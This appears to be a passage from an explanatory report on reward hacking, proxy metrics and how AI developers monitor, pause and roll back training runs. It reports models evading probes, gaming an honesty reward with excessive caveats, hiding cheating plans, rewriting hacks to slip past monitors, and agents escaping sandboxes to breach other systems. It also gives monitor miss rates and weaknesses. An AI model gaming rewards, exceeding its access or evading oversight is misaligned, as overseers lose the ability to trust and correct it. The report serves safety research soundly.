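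The more influence the penalty had, the less the models hacked, with a correlation of −0.65 across the set-ups. Light or infrequent penalties had no effect, because hacking remained worthwhile without evading the monitor. More influence also went with more evasion of the probes, but this correlation was only 0.24 in magnitude, so the penalty's strength explains about 6% of the variation in evasion. In the most extreme set-up, which used a double-weight proportional penalty, the models in 40% of the runs gave only wrong answers, because lowering the probe's score had become more rewarding than solving the problems.

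The gentlest method was to drop flagged samples from training instead of penalising them. The model learns nothing from a dropped sample, so it gets no direct reward for changing how it appears to the monitor. But dropping samples still applies selection pressure. If a batch contains four hacks and the monitor removes three, the fourth gets as much reward as a correct solution.

The results fit this description. With probes, dropping samples completely prevented the change in activations, but models still learned to hack by exploiting the mistakes the probes already made. With judges, dropping samples had no benefit. In the medical environment, a probe with dropped samples, a lower threshold and easier problems reduced hacking by 22.4%, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Dropping samples contributed to this reduction. In the biography environment, the same combination reduced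 hacking by only 9%, and the probe would have done slightly better without dropping. That probe detected only about 30% of the hacks that emerged during training, so most were never dropped. A more capable judge with penalties and a lower threshold reduced hacking in that environment by 86.2%.

Dropping samples is therefore a good way to keep a probe readable, which is useful if the developer also wants to use the probe as a trigger, but it does not reliably stop hacking.

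Some interventions don't use the monitor, so they put no pressure on the metric. When Wong and colleagues replaced hard programming problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%, and those that did started about 70 steps later. Easier problems address a cause of the hacking, because a model that can solve more problems honestly has less to gain from the loophole. Extending the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems did more than delay the hacking.

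All of these experiments used one small model and loopholes the researchers knew in advance, so they could label every hack. A developer facing an unknown loophole could not measure how much accuracy a monitor had lost.

### Stopping before the true reward can fall

A developer who has to optimise a proxy could try to stop while further optimisation is still certain to help. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the geometry of reinforcement learning to derive a rule for when to stop.

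When the number of situations and actions is finite, a policy corresponds to a list of numbers, η, which records how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Its expected reward is η · R, which multiplies each frequency by the reward for that action in that situation and adds the results. The possible lists form a solid shape with flat faces. Training moves η through this shape in the direction that increases the proxy reward fastest.

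The proxy reward and the true reward each define a direction in the shape, and θ is the angle between them. While the point is inside the shape, it can move straight along the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if θ is below 90°. When the point hits a face, it has to slide along that face, which turns its path away from the proxy's direction by an angle α. In the worst case, the path and the true reward's direction lie on opposite sides of the proxy's direction, so the angle between them is α + θ. If this angle exceeds 90°, the true reward may be falling while the proxy still rises.

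The developer doesn't know the true direction but can measure α from how efficiently the proxy rises. The rule is to stop as soon as

(gain in proxy reward) ÷ (distance moved by η) < sin θ × (length of the proxy reward vector)

Here the length excludes any part of the reward vector that can't affect the ranking of policies. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

Suppose the length is 1 and the developer is confident that θ is at most 30°, so the limit is 0.5. Training starts with a gain of 1.0 per unit of distance. After the first face, the gain falls to 0.7, which means α is about 46°. α + θ is then at most 76°, so the true reward must still be rising. After the next face, the gain falls to 0.4 and α is about 66°. α + θ could then be as high as 96°, so the true reward could be falling. The rule stops training before this stretch, although the proxy could still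 improve.

If θ is an upper bound, the true reward can't have fallen at any step before the stop. If the gain per unit of distance also declines steadily, as it does when training always follows the steepest path, no other stopping point on that path gives a better worst-case result. If the gain doesn't decline steadily, the rule may stop at a worse point, but the true reward still can't have fallen before the stop. If θ is set too small, the true reward can fall before the stop, and the outcome can be as bad as with no rule.

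Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small simulated problems, such as finding a path across a grid, with 30,400 combinations of settings and random rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases without the rule, and in none with it. But using the rule lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem. This is because the rule stops when any true reward within the angle could fall, even if nearly all the others would keep rising. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

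The angle is the hardest part to supply. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from occasional measurements of the true reward, such as expert judgements. That can go badly wrong if the measurements miss a rare flaw in the proxy, because the bound on the angle has to account for flaws the developer doesn't know about. Suppose a policy chooses among 101 answers. Both rewards are +1 for 50 of them and −1 for another 50. The last answer has a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 0. The angle is about 45°, but a developer who compared the two rewards only on the first 100 answers would put it at 0°. The rule would then never stop training, and the policy would end up always giving the last answer.

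For a language model, the developer would also have to estimate how often each of an astronomical number of situations occurs. So for now, the rule is more useful as an idea for a trigger than as a ready-made one. If each further unit of change in behaviour brings a smaller gain in reward, the developer has a reason to measure the target, even if nobody can calculate the exact limit.

### Keeping a metric informative

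Luck is the easiest of these problems to deal with. After choosing the best of 100 checkpoints, the developer can measure the winner again on fresh questions. Its expected proxy score then falls from 3.5 to 1.8, because the noise from the first measurement doesn't carry over. This takes one more evaluation, but it can't remove an error that recurs on every set of questions.

A common suggestion for the other problems is to hold some metrics out of training, so that no intervention depends on them. Wong and colleagues tested this with three judges that had played no part in training. In three runs, the judge that supplied the penalty lost 43% of its accuracy, while the held-out judges lost 34%, 33% and 30%. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and the one for the 30% loss runs from 12% to 48%. The policy had learned to exploit weaknesses that the judges shared. In their survey of reward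 hacking, Wang and colleagues also warn that when developers keep retraining the evaluator alongside the policy, the two can settle into shared blind spots instead of removing them.

A held-out metric should therefore work differently from the one in use. If the monitor reads answers, the held-out metric might be hidden tests run on the model's programs, or human ratings. The repair company could set aside a small panel of professional plumbers and electricians whose scores never influence a rollback or a reward. Once the company rejects a recipe because of the panel's scores, it is selecting recipes on those scores too.

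Another proposal is to rotate the metrics, so that none is optimised for long. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tried this. The losses of the held-out judges suggest that rotating similar judges would achieve little, since a policy that learned to evade one would already have learned much of what it needed to evade the next. Rotation might work better with metrics whose mistakes have little in common. The polygon-packing researchers in effect made such a switch when they abandoned their failed proxy and ran the full search.

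The remaining option is to test the agreement between proxy and target again after each intervention. Shi and colleagues' system did this in every round, and the tests showed that the internal score was no longer a good proxy. This is only one success, and nobody ran the same search without the check for comparison.

The test is worth repeating even when the model seems to behave well. In one experiment, Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three earlier runs. The probe suppressed hacking both in repeats of those runs and in seven new ones. The model's activations didn't shift away from the probe in the repeats, but in the new runs they shifted as much as they had with the ordinary probe. A developer who saw only that hacking was rare would have concluded that the probe worked as well as before.

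The repair company can run this test by comparing the raters' score with the score predicted from answer length. After the length penalty in the earlier example, length predicted 7.0 and the raters gave 5.6. Rating 100 answers costs $200 and gives an average with a standard error of 0.2, which is more than enough to detect a gap of 1.4 points. A gap of 0.3 points would take about 350 answers, or $700, for an 80% chance of detection. If the gap is real, the company should stop using its old length limit until it has remeasured how length relates to the raters' score on answers from the changed model.

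## How do AI laboratories decide to pause or roll back a training run?

Most triggers in the earlier sections protect the quality of the finished model. The largest developers also need triggers for harm during training, because a model that learns by using tools can damage real systems before the run ends. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted the training of their most capable models and published some of their reasons.

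### OpenAI's rule of August 2026

The most explicit rule appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a post of 18 August. It has five steps:

1. Activation classifiers, a kind of probe, read the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. When they flag something, automated investigators examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. They look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
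3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing the concern.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The proxy metric is the monitors' verdict, and the target signal is what a full human investigation would find. The teams pause the run when they are uncertain, which makes sense if a missed breach costs far more than a needless pause. Suppose a needless pause costs $1 million and a timely one avoids a net loss of $99 million. The cost rule then sets the threshold for pausing at a 1% chance of a real breach, so the teams should let the run continue only if they are more than 99% sure that the alarm is false.

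*Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's wording, people decide whether to pause. Unlike a rollback, a pause leaves the model unchanged, so if the developer repairs nothing in the meantime, the same model resumes training in the same environment.

In August the rule covered all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, a predecessor of OpenAI's Astra model. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities and extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running the model to produce outputs. The company did not say what share of its total compute it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%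 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out, so outsiders can't calculate how much compute monitoring uses overall.

### Changes since August

According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four layers by the end of October: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that the last layer compares the agent's transcript with network records in sensitive workloads before it decides whether to alert a person.

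In the biggest change for training, frontier reinforcement-learning runs now skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* attributes this to the probes' sensitivity. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, even if that meant false alarms, so they may flag so much of a frontier run that they save the reviewer no work. The reviewer checks an agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. Turns can be long, so OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The 20% estimate predates these changes and may no longer hold.

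Where OpenAI still uses the probes, it also sends a random 5% of unflagged activity to the reviewer. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

### Anthropic's rollback and paused environments

Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it rolled back a training run in February 2026, discarding three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers and caveats, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty.

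Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint from before this behaviour appeared. It also changed the training environments, which consist of tasks, the software the model works in and the code that calculates the reward. Without those changes, the model might well have learned the same habits again. Anthropic describes people noticing the behaviour rather than a count passing a threshold, although a developer could easily count such notes and disclaimers and set a limit on them.

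In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could vet them. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated those only after repairing them.

After the incidents it disclosed in the summer, Anthropic also stopped running pre-release models in its higher-risk environments for several weeks. During that time it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape or probe an environment. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused, pending either manual review or an updated classifier.

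Anthropic also admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer. A monitor's detection rate therefore overstates how well the whole procedure works. If a monitor flags 90% of flawed environments and reviewers wrongly dismiss 20% of those flags, the company catches 72%. OpenAI's teams could make the same mistake, since its rule gives them half an hour to decide whether an alert is false.

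An Anthropic experiment supports treating reward hacking as a reason to intervene. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that earlier models had exploited or that reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The model had behaved much better before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change. But all 80 environments were exploitable, so the experiment can't show how much reward hacking would cause similar harm in an ordinary run.

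### What set off the pauses of 2026

The companies' accounts point to several kinds of cause:

| Month | Intervention | What set it off |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic rolls back three days of training | Behaviour noticed during the run |
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its environments | Flawed environments and errors in the training software |
| July | OpenAI stops frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using internet tools | An incident found afterwards |
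| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks and puts its largest planned run on hold | The July incident and preliminary evidence about Astra's capabilities |
| August | OpenAI keeps many Astra workloads paused until they meet stricter security rules | A capability assessment against a stated threshold |
| August | Anthropic pauses higher-risk environments | Incidents found afterwards |
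| September | OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning for 11 days | A monitor's alert during a training run |

Only the September pause clearly began with a running monitor. Under the August rule, teams should pause the activity in question, but OpenAI paused all its frontier reinforcement learning, so people still decided how much to pause. The February rollback nearly qualifies, but Anthropic has not described a fixed trigger rule behind it.

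The capability threshold comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards for each level of risk. OpenAI acted when it judged that Astra *might* have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. This kind of assessment measures how much damage a model could do, not whether its training is going wrong.

The two-week pause in August is the hardest to classify because misalignment was a concern alongside the incident and Astra's capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to a report quoted by the blog thezvi.

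None of these accounts attributes a pause to loss, KL divergence or entropy. Companies probably respond to such metrics routinely without announcing it, so the public record over-represents the dramatic cases. From that record, most of the large decisions appear to have been ad hoc. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the field needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead.

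OpenAI has since moved towards more regular decisions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage of development, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). In December, OpenAI added that it uses the misalignment flags it tracks across training steps to help decide whether to continue or modify training. Of these practices, this is the closest to a trigger metric monitored throughout training.

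During a full pause, a monitor can't show when it is safe to resume, because the alerts stop whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, before resuming on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, then repaired the weaknesses they found. This tested the containment directly but revealed less about whether the models had become less inclined to attempt an escape.

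### Keeping the chain of thought away from graders

Many of these monitors read the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. This helps detect cheating because the chain of thought often contains the model's plan to cheat. OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought while training reasoning models. The graders that set the reward may judge answers and actions, and monitors and people can still read the reasoning.

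Suppose a coding agent writes "I'll hard-code the expected outputs" and then does so. If a grader reads this sentence and subtracts points, the agent can avoid the penalty by solving the task honestly or by cheating without mentioning it, and training may reinforce either one. If the grader sees only the program, leaving out the sentence doesn't affect the score, so no update directly favours hiding the plan.

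The separation limits the pressure on the signal but doesn't remove it. Training on answers can change how a model reasons, and rolling back runs based on the monitor's results still favours models that the monitor doesn't flag. The policy also shields only the reasoning from direct pressure. OpenAI is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour, so training still acts directly on the actions that its monitors examine.

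Anthropic follows a similar practice. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), it does not train directly against its monitors but sometimes acts on what they find. To limit the indirect pressure this creates, staff build a small separate test that reproduces the problem a monitor revealed, and they develop the remedy against that test. They take the training data for the remedy from a third source. The original monitor can then provide a fresh check on whether the remedy worked.

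Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally broken the separation between the chain of thought and the reward. In about 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a technical error let the reward code see the chain of thought. Anthropic does not know how much this affected the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the chain of thought in some runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. A developer who relies on the chain of thought as a signal should therefore check automatically what the reward code can read. OpenAI reports that it now also evaluates during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

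A chain of thought can mislead a monitor even without such an error. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own security incidents, and those that block actions in real time caught the incidents reliably. Monitors that read the chain of thought afterwards would have missed one, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the setting as simulated.

### Published error rates and lead times

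Anthropic has published a partial miss rate for its training monitor, based on an April test of a key component against a set of realistic reward hacks. Anthropic reports that the component flagged about 90% of the hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. The hacks it did not detect reliably included some that complete only the graded part of a task and one that states a wrong answer confidently enough to convince a grader.

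Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite detectable hacks to make them harder to spot. None fell below the threshold for a severe issue after one attempt, but about 40% did when the model had up to 50 edits and access to the monitor's reasoning. These tests covered hacks Anthropic already knew about, and they give no false-alarm rate.

A later search shows how much that rate matters when real cases are rare. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a Claude model review the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe.

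OpenAI's August post contains no false-alarm rate, miss rate or measured lead time. The company had said of an earlier monitor for coding agents that it could not yet confidently measure false-negative rates on open-ended real traffic, according to IT Brief Australia. In October it released timings for two cases, which Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports:

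- In September, the monitoring flagged a model's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.
- When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July through its new monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. This was more than 30 hours before the agents breached another company's systems.

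The September case is stronger evidence than the replay because it happened in real use. OpenAI ran the replay itself, without published independent validation, and had expanded the monitors after studying the same incident. Even if the two cases were a random sample, detecting both would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 16% (at 95% confidence).

Outsiders can therefore judge that OpenAI's monitors can raise an alarm quickly and that both companies have been willing to stop training. They can't calculate from these figures how likely an alarm is to be real, or how many problems raise no alarm. METR and Redwood Research, independent AI safety evaluators that were given some access, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have kept some agent actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its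 production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

The random 5% sample could provide one of the missing figures, the share of problems that the probes fail to detect. Frontier reinforcement-learning runs bypass the probes, so they would still need a separate audit.
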